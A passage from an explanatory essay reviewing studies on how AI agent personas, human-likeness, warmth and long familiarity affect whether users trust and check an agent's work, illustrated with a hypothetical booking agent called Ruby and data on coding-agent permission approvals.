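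The study is a weak test of familiarity, because 21 of the 38 participants said they didn't know the volunteer. On average, participants rated the look-alike's familiarity at 4.72 out of 7 and the other figure's at 4.27, a small gap given that only the look-alike was supposed to be someone they knew. The figures also differed in other ways that could affect trust, such as hairstyle or skin colour, so the look-alike's higher ratings may not come from recognition. Despite those ratings, participants were no more willing to take a risk on the look-alike than on the other figure.

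*I don't like my avatar* (2025) compared digital doubles of participants, acquaintances and strangers. Participants found avatars with familiar faces less real and liked them less, especially when the avatars looked realistic. They judged copies of themselves most harshly. A user who builds a lifelike model of her brother may be less disappointed with it than with a model of herself, but she could still like it less than an invented face.

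### Famous faces

Celebrity personas have had mixed results. Van Veggel, Liebrecht and Kamoen (2025, *How Life-like Digital Humans in Voting Advice Applications Can Stimulate Young Voters*) tested them before the 2024 European elections in a tool that helps people decide how to vote. Young voters could ask a chatbot in the tool about political topics. Asking questions resembles one part of supervision, since a user who asks more may understand more before choosing.

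In the first study, 81 students in academic education used the chatbot without a digital human, with a well-known one or with an unknown one. The second study involved 199 students in practical education and also varied the digital human's expertise. Students in both studies considered the tool a relevant source of information. But using a well-known digital human did not improve the political outcomes, students' evaluations of the tool or their behaviour while using it, and neither did using an expert one in the second study.

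These results make it less likely that a famous face gives any agent a large advantage, but smaller effects remain possible. If the 81 students were split evenly among the three versions, with 27 in each, a comparison between two versions had 80% power only to detect differences of about 0.76 standard deviations or more. The second study was larger, and if half of its students saw a well-known figure, it had the same power to detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations.

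The finding about expertise also complicates the explanation of the Purdue study. If people readily credit an agent with a person's expertise, an expert figure should have helped in the voting tool. Perhaps it didn't because the young voters had to take a stranger's or a celebrity's expertise on trust, while Howard's students had seen his for themselves. Or people may want neutral information about politics and not care who presents it. Researchers could test the first explanation by building the voting tool around the young voters' own politics teacher.

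Fame did make one difference in the second study, where students found the unknown digital humans eerier than the well-known ones. People sometimes feel uneasy about artificial figures that look almost human, a reaction known as the uncanny valley. A face they have often seen on screen may feel less strange when software animates it.

People may trust a chatbot more if its avatar seems less eerie. Song and Shin (2024), in *Uncanny Valley Effects on Chatbot Trust, Purchase Intention, and Adoption Intention*, asked 185 people to shop with the help of a chatbot. Its avatar was either a moving, highly realistic figure or a still cartoon, and either a celebrity or an unknown person. According to *Enhancing Trust in Telepresence*, whether the avatar was a celebrity changed how its realism affected eeriness, which in turn affected trust and behaviour.

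On this account, a celebrity persona could raise trust because the user finds the agent less creepy, even if they don't associate it with any of the celebrity's qualities. If so, the effect should largely disappear for an agent that has a cartoon avatar or only sends text, since neither is likely to seem eerie even without the persona.

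## Human-likeness and warmth as other explanations

The woman chose Ruby's name, avatar and voice, but those features also make software seem more human, and the voice she picked is probably friendlier than text on a screen. If she trusts Ruby more than a plain booking tool, it may not be because she chose the persona. She might have trusted an agent with the same face and voice just as much if someone else had designed it.

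Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human qualities to things that are not human. Human-likeness here means the features that encourage it, such as a face, a voice or the use of "I". Warmth means a friendly manner, including praise and emojis. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other, as in a lifelike avatar with a cold manner.

### A doctor's picture on a diabetes app

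*Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a picture of a person changes how people use an automated aid. The 90 participants, half of them students and half aged 64 to 83, each answered 30 questions about managing diabetes, which none of them had. Some worked alone. The others had a smartphone app that suggested an answer to every question and was wrong on ten. The app showed a picture of either gears or a smiling young doctor, and its suggestions were the same in both versions.

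Participants could agree with a suggestion, disagree with it, or first "peek" at the other possible answers, for which they lost 30 seconds. Pak and colleagues gave each response a dependence score: 1 for disagreeing at once, 2 for peeking and then disagreeing, 3 for peeking and then agreeing, and 4 for agreeing at once.

| | App with gears | App with doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Trust out of 7, younger adults | 4.46 | 5.40 |
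| Trust out of 7, older adults | 5.20 | 5.12 |
| Dependence out of 4, younger adults | 2.98 | 3.29 |
| Dependence out of 4, older adults | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Correct answers, younger adults | 62% | 65% |
| Correct answers, older adults | 63% | 66% |

The doctor's picture increased dependent behaviour in both age groups, but it increased reported trust only among younger adults. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions of the app.

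The dependence score combines agreement and checking. Someone who agrees with half of the suggestions averages 2.5 whether they never peek or peek every time. The higher scores with the doctor could therefore reflect more agreement, fewer peeks or both. Peeking was also a weak check, since it revealed the other options but no new evidence about which was right.

Relying on the app made sense for most people in this experiment, because participants without it got about half of the questions right, while accepting every suggestion would have given a score of 67%. Overall accuracy also can't show how many of the ten wrong suggestions people accepted.

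The picture showed a doctor, so participants may have thought the app had medical expertise, much as the Purdue participants may have thought an agent had a professor's knowledge. A picture of a smiling gardener would have been a better test of human-likeness alone, because it wouldn't suggest medical expertise.

### More human, but not more trusted

Reviews of many studies suggest that human-likeness has some effect on average, though their estimates of its size differ. Pak and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis by Yee and colleagues, which combined 25 studies of faces in computer interfaces. A human-like face correlated weakly with people's opinions of the interface (0.16) and with their performance (0.09). Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, cite a 2021 analysis by Roesler and colleagues of 78 studies of robots, which found a medium-sized benefit, including for trust.

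Haresamudram and colleagues found no such benefit in their own experiment. They recruited 800 people to watch a three-minute video in which a woman plans a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a loudspeaker or a humanoid robot, and had one of four voices: a basic synthetic voice, a more advanced one, a man's recorded voice, or the same recording edited to sound robotic. Some viewers found the edited voice unclear or unpleasant, so the main analysis left it out.

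The man's real voice made Otto seem 0.41 points more human on a five-point scale than the basic synthetic voice did. Oddly, the loudspeaker seemed slightly more human than the robot. But neither body nor voice significantly affected trust, whether the questions were about human qualities, such as integrity, or a tool's qualities, such as reliability.

With nearly 200 people per voice, the study had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between two voices. It could have missed a smaller effect, especially since the effect of voice on trust in Otto as a tool narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051). Otto also completed its task in every video, which gave viewers a good reason to trust every version.

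In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley (2023) had people judge whether a simulated nuclear reactor was safe, both alone and with an agent that was right 93% of the time. Giving the agent human-like features improved neither trust nor performance, but it also didn't make participants perceive the agent as more human. Users may therefore not register features that a designer considers human, and the experiment can't show how trust or performance would change if they did.

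*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) found that adding a voice made a simulated chatbot seem more human. In the experiment, 2,165 Americans put 20 set questions to the chatbot. Some only read its answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, although the words were the same. They did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were no less likely to say they would check its answers against other sources. For travel questions, people were more likely to say they would check when the system both spoke and called itself "I", but this was one of many combinations tested and may be due to chance.

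The same experiment shows why correlations are weak evidence here. People who saw the system as more human also rated it as more trustworthy. But the voice made the system seem more human without detectably raising its trustworthiness ratings, so the correlation may reflect something else, such as a generally favourable opinion of the system.

The effect of human-likeness may also depend on the user's country. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with a bot whose design and manner varied separately. The human-like design had a name, a human emoji, informal language and an uneven reply speed. The warm manner included empathy and follow-up questions about the user. Compared with the plainest bot, each change alone raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.2 points out of 5, and both together by 0.39. Trust,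 measured by questionnaires and a game played for points, did not rise in every country, and a design that raised it in one country could lower it in another.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that when several AIs gave advice at once, making them more human-like had no robust effect on people's accuracy, because it did not create enough pressure to conform.

### Liking one agent and following another

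Sidney Scott-Sharoni, then a doctoral student in psychology at Georgia Tech, found that people liked human-like agents better but followed robotic ones more. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes her four experiments. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answers and could then change their own. The more human they rated the AI, the less they switched to its answers.

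She then had a voice agent take part in moral decisions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. Again, participants preferred the human-like agent but listened more to the robotic one. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation with a human-like agent fell as the game went on, while cooperation with a robotic one stayed steady. Scott-Sharoni had predicted this because she expected people to retaliate when a human-like agent failed to cooperate. In the last experiment, which simulated a self-driving car, participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

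Georgia Tech gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is unclear how much less people followed the human-like agents. The trivia result is also a correlation between two things participants did. Someone who noticed the AI making a mistake might have called it more human for that reason.

Georgia Tech treats weaker compliance as a problem because its examples include systems that people ought to obey, such as a robotic guide dog. But a supervisor sometimes ought to overrule the AI, as the woman should when Ruby proposes a flight that lands after the ceremony. If a human-like persona makes her less willing to follow Ruby's advice, she may stop more bad bookings, but probably more good ones too.

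### Objectivity and betrayal

Scott-Sharoni's explanation is that people think machines are more objective than humans, so they give more weight to an agent that seems like a machine. Georgia Tech calls this belief automation bias, though the term usually refers to a behaviour.

Hedrih's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (2023) describes a study in *Acta Psychologica* that supports part of the explanation. People conformed more to an AI than to a human in counting tasks, which have one correct answer, but more to a human when interpreting images. If the same pattern held for robotic and human-like agents, the robotic agent should have lost its advantage on moral questions, but Scott-Sharoni found that it didn't. The two results don't strictly conflict, because both of her agents were AIs and people may not treat a human-like AI as they would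 a human.

For Ruby, the objectivity explanation predicts that the effect of human-likeness depends on the type of error. The woman might accept the wedding date more readily from a plain tool because it is a matter of fact, but she might prefer a human-like agent's opinion about which hotel is charming.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* presents a theory that human-likeness raises the fear of betrayal. According to the theory, when an AI that seems to have agency (a capacity to think, plan and act) fails its users, they feel more betrayed than they would by a simple tool, and anticipating that feeling makes them reluctant to depend on the AI. A name and a voice might therefore raise trust by making an AI seem capable and kind, but also lower it by making failure seem worse.

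A simple calculation shows how these effects could compete. Suppose the woman thinks an agent will get a booking right with probability *p*. A correct booking saves her time worth *G*, while a wrong one costs her *L* in money and *B* in feelings of betrayal. Letting the agent book without a check is then worth:

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × (*L* + *B*)

Suppose *G* is $30 and *L* is $420, and she expects a plain tool to be right 95% of the time. If she would not feel betrayed by a plain tool, skipping the check is worth $7.50 to her. If Ruby's persona adds a betrayal cost of $200, the value falls to −$2.50, so she is better off checking. But if the persona also convinces her that Ruby is right 97% of the time, the value rises to $10.50. In this invented case, two extra percentage points of perceived reliability more than offset the $200 betrayal cost.

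INSEAD Knowledge presents a theory rather than an experiment, and Scott-Sharoni's results fit it only loosely. Her players turned against a human-like agent after it let them down, while the theory is about people who hold back because they expect to be let down. The theory also explains little about trivia, where a wrong answer is hardly a betrayal.

The theory also holds that people judge the AI itself when it seems to act on its own, and its designer when it doesn't. So if Meta put a new model under Ruby's name, a user who thought of Ruby as the one doing the work might not ask what the company had changed.

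### A warm chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Most of these experiments did not record whether people checked anything. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded this with a browser extension that logged every page participants opened. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could message the chatbot, press a web search button or use any other source.

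The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot's initial answers were rewritten versions of the neutral one's, so the facts stayed the same. Each rewritten answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm.

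People were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers when it was warm. The effect was 0.72 in log-odds (*p* = 0.030), which roughly doubles the odds of agreement. Someone with a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 47% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds.

Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. They suggest that conflicting information makes people uncertain, and that warmth then nudges them towards the chatbot's answer. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66, *p* = 0.057), so there is little sign that warmth worked differently when the chatbot was wrong. Warmth may have made people readier to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, which would be a shift in criterion with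 no change in sensitivity. The estimate for all answers together was smaller and not significant (0.47, *p* = 0.077), which is a reason to repeat the experiment before relying on either interpretation.

Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers people gave when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had three wrong options, so someone who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

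The researchers detected no effect of warmth on checking, but they could have missed a large one. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. When people are this consistent, asking six questions provides little more information about each person than asking one. The odds ratio for the effect of warmth on visiting such pages has a confidence interval from about 0.1 to 3.

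Users' own attitudes predicted their behaviour better:

- **Trust in chatbots.** People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open outside sources and more likely to question the same chatbot further. They accepted more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones.
- **Perceived difficulty.** People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and were more likely to visit ordinary web pages.
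- **Knowledge of chatbots.** People who said they knew more about the technology did better when the chatbot was wrong, though they did not check significantly more often. They may have been better at judging what they found.

The trust result supports the premise that people who trust an agent more check it less, whereas Pyae's survey did not. Another advantage is that the researchers observed the checking. But they asked about trust after the task, so catching errors may have lowered participants' trust. The stronger of Drzakowski's two results has the same problem.

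Visiting more ordinary web pages was not associated with more correct answers, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. Many participants checked web pages and still answered incorrectly. Participants also knew that the extension was recording them, and people willing to install it may not be typical users.

### Warmth combined with personal references

An agent that reads its user's email can mention her job and hobbies, and it can also sound friendly. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested both features in an experiment with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional city planning to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence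 in the experts from 0 to 100.

They then talked to an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same counterarguments with everyone and did not tell people what to decide. The warm assistant added greetings, praise and emojis. The personal one said it would explain the matter in terms of the participant's background, then drew analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. Afterwards, participants decided again and updated their confidence in the experts.

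| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal references | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, personal references | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, no personal references | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, personal references | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plainest assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal references made the assistant significantly less persuasive, by almost 8 points after adjustment for participants' traits. An assistant with both was not significantly less persuasive than the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may suit a warm assistant better than a neutral one, where they may seem out of place. They also note that these references made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have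 diluted the arguments.

People's decisions did not follow the same pattern. Among those who had first approved the budget, 57% switched to rejecting it, whether the assistant was warm or neutral. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 percentage points either way, so warmth is unlikely to have a large effect on this decision. Personal references made no significant difference either.

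Neither feature significantly changed trust in the assistant. People who considered it more honest and unbiased were more likely to end up rejecting the budget, but they rated its honesty after deciding. More agreeable people were less likely to reject the budget, perhaps because they preferred to stay with the experts. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant less but followed it more. In *The Decision to Verify*, similar knowledge helped people avoid wrong answers. These findings are compatible because following the flood assistant was not a mistake.

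The task had no correct answer, so the experiment measured reliance but not overreliance, and there were no errors for participants to catch. Because every group talked to an assistant, the experiment also can't rule out that some people switched simply because they thought about the budget again.

### What human-likeness and warmth could explain

Human-likeness and warmth can explain a persona effect only if the persona changed them. In the Bristol robot study, both groups took advice from the same model of robot, so human-likeness probably doesn't explain why people who kept the robot they had customized felt a greater sense of ownership. The same goes for Tong's escape-room game, where designers and non-designers used identical chatbots. But in the Purdue study, a lifelike copy of a professor may have seemed more human or friendlier than a generic figure, so these traits could explain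 some of the difference.

Human-likeness and warmth are more plausible explanations when a study compares an agent that has a persona with one that has none. Human-likeness could then explain why people like the agent more or think its answers are more accurate, and warmth could partly explain their readiness to agree with it. There is much less reason to think either trait would explain a fall in checking. The doctor's picture raised a score that only partly reflected checking, and *The Decision to Verify* could not precisely measure the effect of warmth on checking.

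These traits could also hide a persona effect. Suppose designing Ruby makes the woman more willing to approve its proposals, while its human-likeness makes her less willing, as Scott-Sharoni's results suggest it might. A comparison between Ruby and a plain booking tool could then show no difference, even though both had an effect.

### Separating choice from human-likeness

To tell these influences apart, researchers could use a factorial design, which varies two or more things independently and tests every combination. They would randomly assign participants to one of four groups:

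| | Plain agent | Human-like agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned** | Receives a code name and icon colour that another participant chose | Receives a name, face and voice that another participant chose |
| **Chosen** | Chooses a code name and icon colour | Chooses a name, face and voice |

As in Tong's game, each persona would go both to the person who chose it and to someone who didn't. Choosing a plain agent should take as long and offer as many options as choosing a human-like one, so that the groups don't also differ in effort. All the agents would send the same messages about the same bookings, some of them wrong, and every group would have the same chance to check them.

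Suppose people approve 30% of an agent's wrong bookings when the agent is plain and assigned to them, 32% when it is plain and chosen, 38% when it is human-like and assigned, and 46% when it is human-like and chosen. A study that compared only the first and last groups would find a persona effect of 16 percentage points. With all four groups, it could attribute 8 of those points to human-likeness alone and 2 to choice alone. The remaining 6 come from combining them, perhaps because people grow attached to a character they have created but not to a colour they have picked.

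Detecting the extra 6 points from combining human-likeness and choice would take about 7,900 people in total, assuming 80% power and one wrong booking per person. Under the same assumptions, detecting the average effect in this example would take about 600 people for human-likeness and about 2,900 for choice. The extra effect is harder to detect because its estimate is a difference between two differences, which has twice the margin of error of either average effect.

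The researchers could add warmth as a third factor by having half of the agents in each group send friendlier versions of the same messages. Before the main experiment, they should confirm that people see the human-like agents as more human, since participants in Cockram and colleagues' study did not.

A similar design would work for a persona modelled on someone the user knows. The agent could represent either the user's brother or a stranger, and either speak in that person's voice or send plain text under his name. If the user checked the text-only agent less when it had her brother's name, a human-like voice could not be the reason.

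## Familiarity that grows with use

After a year with Ruby, the woman might approve its flight requests with barely a glance. By then she will have seen many of the agent's bookings, all proposed in the same voice.

The agent's bookings are evidence of how often it goes wrong, so a good record can justify checking less. Comfort with its name, voice and manner doesn't justify this, because she would have grown just as comfortable with an agent that made twice as many mistakes. Over a year the evidence and the comfort grow together, so she may not know which of them has made her relax.

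### How much a good record proves

Suppose she has carefully checked 50 bookings and found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, because by a common rule of thumb, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval after *n* checks without an error is 3/*n*. She would need about 300 checks without an error to bring that limit down to 1%.

A booking that she approved without reading is weaker evidence that Ruby is reliable, even if it caused no trouble, because she might never discover some mistakes, such as Ruby paying $60 more than it had to. Once she starts checking less, she gathers evidence more slowly, while the voice grows more familiar at the same pace as before. The evidence also applies only to the kinds of task Ruby has done, so a year of good domestic flights gives her little reason to think Ruby understands visa rules.

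People tend to like a thing more after encountering it many times, even if they have learned nothing about it. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. In experiments that Robert Zajonc published in 1968, people judged nonsense words more favourably when they had seen them more often. The effect concerns liking, and users who like an AI persona more do not necessarily check its work less.

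### Watching for a rare failure

People can also become worse at monitoring a system that has no persona. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which participants manually flew a simulated aircraft while watching several of its displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions.

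Realistic levels of automation reliability severely impaired participants' monitoring, which declined further as they gained experience. They also did worse when the displays were harder to monitor. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to cover the same two studies. It also reports that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often were poorer monitors overall.

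Trust rose and monitoring fell as the automation became more reliable, but that doesn't show that trust caused the drop in monitoring. People have good reason to trust a system that rarely fails, and they also get little practice at spotting its failures.

Given these studies, if users of a named agent check less after a year than they did in their first week, the persona may have had nothing to do with it. To find out, researchers would need to know how much checking declined among users of a plain tool over the same period.

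### Opening the right readings and missing the error

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at before they accepted a machine's diagnosis. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule while doing two smaller tasks. When something broke, such as a valve, an automated aid named the cause. Students could verify this by opening tank levels, flow rates and other readings, and the researchers knew which ones they needed to check for each diagnosis. The students had trained for hours, and the researchers had warned them that the aid was imperfect and that they should check it.

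In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid and 14 without one. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks, then a wrong one. Until then, students had opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, with no significant decline. Over time they dropped only readings that were useful but not essential, a reduction that experience can justify.

Even so, 18 of the 42 students with the aid accepted its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. Only the students who caught the error slowed down over the readings that contradicted the aid.

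After a hundred bookings in which her emails matched the itinerary, the woman might skim past the word "Friday" in the same way.

Manzey and colleagues examined these lapses in a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the screen had shown it was much too low. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

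### The effect of a first failure

The second experiment also varied what students had been through before that test. Some had received five correct diagnoses and others 20. Half of each group had also seen the aid make a mistake at the very start. The table gives the number who accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
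| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing one failure cut the share of people who accepted the wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. The researchers reported *p* < 0.03, but with only 11 such errors an exact test is more suitable, and it gives about 0.049. In earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues with a similar task, people were also more inclined to accept the aid's diagnoses without proper verification if they had never seen it fail.

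The longer run of correct diagnoses made no detectable difference, with six errors among 44 students after five diagnoses and five among 44 after 20. This is some evidence against the idea that each success makes people a little more careless, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 14 percentage points either way, so a moderate effect remains possible.

Checking also did not fall significantly as trust rose. Among students in the longer sessions, an early failure sharply reduced trust, which then recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses. These students did not check less as their trust recovered, and they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% among students who had not seen a failure. Among the latter, trust rose over the first three blocks without a significant fall in checking.

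These results come from following the same people over time, which Pyae's survey of chatbot users could not do. They are evidence against the premise that people check less as their trust grows. But the participants were trained students in sessions of about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months and years outside the laboratory.

A persona might change how strongly a user reacts to an AI's first failure. Ross (2008) found in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* that people in a simulated search of an office building were less likely to agree with a teammate after an obvious error if they believed it was a human rather than a robot. If a human-like agent has a similar effect, Ruby's first wrong booking would make the woman more wary than a plain tool's would. The evidence that people forgive an AI more readily after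 customizing it suggests the opposite.

### Repeated contact with assistants

Araujo and Bol observe in *From speaking like a person to being personal* that most research on conversational agents covers a single meeting. Ischen and colleagues (2024) followed 242 people for 15 days while a virtual assistant suggested recipes that included branded products. As participants' trust in the assistant grew, so did their liking for the brand. The assistant became persuasive only after some interaction.

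Part of that trust may have been deserved, since people could judge whether the recipes appealed to them. But a good soup recipe is poor evidence that one brand of stock is better than another. The study suggests that trust from repeated contact can extend to advice that the contact gave people no chance to test. It can't show whether that trust came from good recipes or a familiar manner, and it measured opinions of a brand rather than whether people caught errors.

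In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 192 users of language models reported that their trust changed with experience and that they learned to judge which answers were plausible. They often verified answers that mattered to their work or private lives, but usually accepted answers to minor questions without checking. This is reasonable if they can tell which requests are minor, but an error in a seemingly minor one, such as a wrong date in a hotel confirmation, can still matter.

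### What experienced users of a coding agent do

The AI company Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That is far more contact than any of these experiments provided. When Anthropic first studied these users' habits, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically.

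Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of its turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.)

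Anthropic's benign interpretation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when needed. If so, oversight could improve even as approvals fall. A user who reads 300 approval prompts for harmless commands may have less attention left for the one that matters than a user who reads none and monitors the results.

The rise in interruptions supports this reading, but users don't always interrupt because they caught an error. When Anthropic had its model classify the reasons, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, or because interrupting is their only way to give input once the agent no longer stops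 for approval.

The comparison is also between different people. Those who reach 750 sessions within months of signing up are unusually keen users, and they may have been readier to approve everything from the start. Since every new user began with manual approval, some of the change may only reflect people finding the setting they wanted.

There is some evidence that the added freedom was deserved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interventions could have fallen because the agent improved or because staff stopped checking its work, so the case for the added freedom depends on the success rate, which the model itself judged.

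*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a later test that measured whether users caught errors. Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline happened within a single session, so a year's attachment to a persona can't explain it. Repetition alone may be enough to cause it. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have reached the fiftieth sooner, in which case the later figure partly reflects hastier people. The testers also had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands.

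In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may be saving their attention for decisions where they expect to disagree, which would be a benign explanation for the difference. The risk is that they overlook the rare permission prompt that needs the same attention.

It is also unclear how far habits from programming carry over to an agent like Ruby. Programmers can test code and review it before release, as Anthropic notes, so stepping in late often does little harm, but the woman can't step in after Ruby has emailed her cousin. Neither study varied the agent's name or manner, so the studies can't show whether users relaxed because of the agent's record or because they had grown used to it.

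### A new model under the old persona

If Ruby's provider replaced the model and kept the persona, the persona would still be familiar, but her record of past bookings would describe the old model's work.

Suppose that Ruby makes 200 purchases a year and gets 1% of them wrong. She has learned to spot-check one in five, and recognises 90% of the mistakes she inspects. The new model gets 5% of purchases wrong. The missed-errors formula gives:

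| | Old model | New model, same checking | New model, more checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 200 purchases | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Share checked | 20% | 20% | 93% |
| Mistakes missed | 1.6 | 8.2 | 1.6 |

If she keeps her old checking habit, she will miss five times as many mistakes. She would have to check nearly everything to miss as few as before.

Her habit made sense with the old model. Say an unnoticed mistake costs her $200 on average and a check takes $4 worth of her time. At a 1% error rate, each check saves her 0.01 × 0.9 × $200 = $1.80, less than the $4 it takes, so checking everything would waste her time. At 5%, each check saves $9. Checking is worth her time once the error rate exceeds about 2.2%.

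Her spot checks would reveal the change only slowly. She would catch a mistake in about 0.9% of purchases, so she would have an even chance of catching the first one within 77 purchases. By then, she would have missed about three others. She would have a 16% chance of catching none all year. She would discover some mistakes without checking, but perhaps only when she arrived at the airport.

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how large an unannounced drop in an aid's reliability must be for people to notice it. Sixty participants checked an aid's judgements about scratches on smartphone screens and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable than in training. When the aid started at 90% reliability, it had to lose about 4.6 percentage points before half of them would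 report a decline within 100 judgements, and 15.7 points before half would report one within 20.

For a four-point loss like Ruby's, the fitted curve implies that about 42% of participants would report a decline within 100 judgements, compared with 9% when nothing had changed. Ruby's decline might be easier to notice, because its errors become five times as common, while a drop from 90% to 86% makes them only 1.4 times as common. On the other hand, unlike the woman, these participants knew to watch for a decline and verified every output.

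People who started with a 75% reliable aid reported smaller declines, with a threshold of 2.5 points after 100 judgements. Part of their advantage was a greater readiness to report a decline, since the curve implies that about 31% of them would have reported one even if there had been none. The difference therefore doesn't show that a good record simply makes people worse at noticing declines.

A new model can also be better overall but worse at one thing. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then releases an update that raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor's experience leads her to trust those errors.

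They tested a simpler version of this with online workers and an AI called Marvin. Workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or choose an option that earned nothing. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Marvin began at 80% accuracy, so accepting every answer would also earn nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

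Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers earned more when the update only removed errors, but when it introduced new kinds of error, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to relearn its weaknesses.

Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary retraining often introduces new errors. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, then retrained them on more data. Every retrained model performed better overall but kept only 40% to 76% of its predecessor's correct answers. Penalising new errors during training could preserve more of those correct answers, at first with little loss of accuracy. These models were much smaller than the language model behind an agent like Ruby, so the percentages may not apply to it.

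Marvin resembles the replaced model because its name stayed the same while its errors changed. But every group saw the same name, so the experiment couldn't test whether the name made the change harder to notice. Workers also saw the result of each decision immediately, so they could learn the new errors much faster than the woman could.

No study appears to have replaced the model behind a familiar persona and tested whether keeping the persona made people miss more errors. Researchers could let people work with an agent for several weeks, then change the model for half of them and, independently, the name and voice for half. If people caught more of the new model's errors when the persona also changed, that would mean the old persona had been delaying them from noticing those errors, and a notice from the provider might help in the same way. The group with a new persona on the old model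 would show the downside of such a signal, which is time spent rechecking an agent that had not become worse.

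## What users of personal agents are asked to approve

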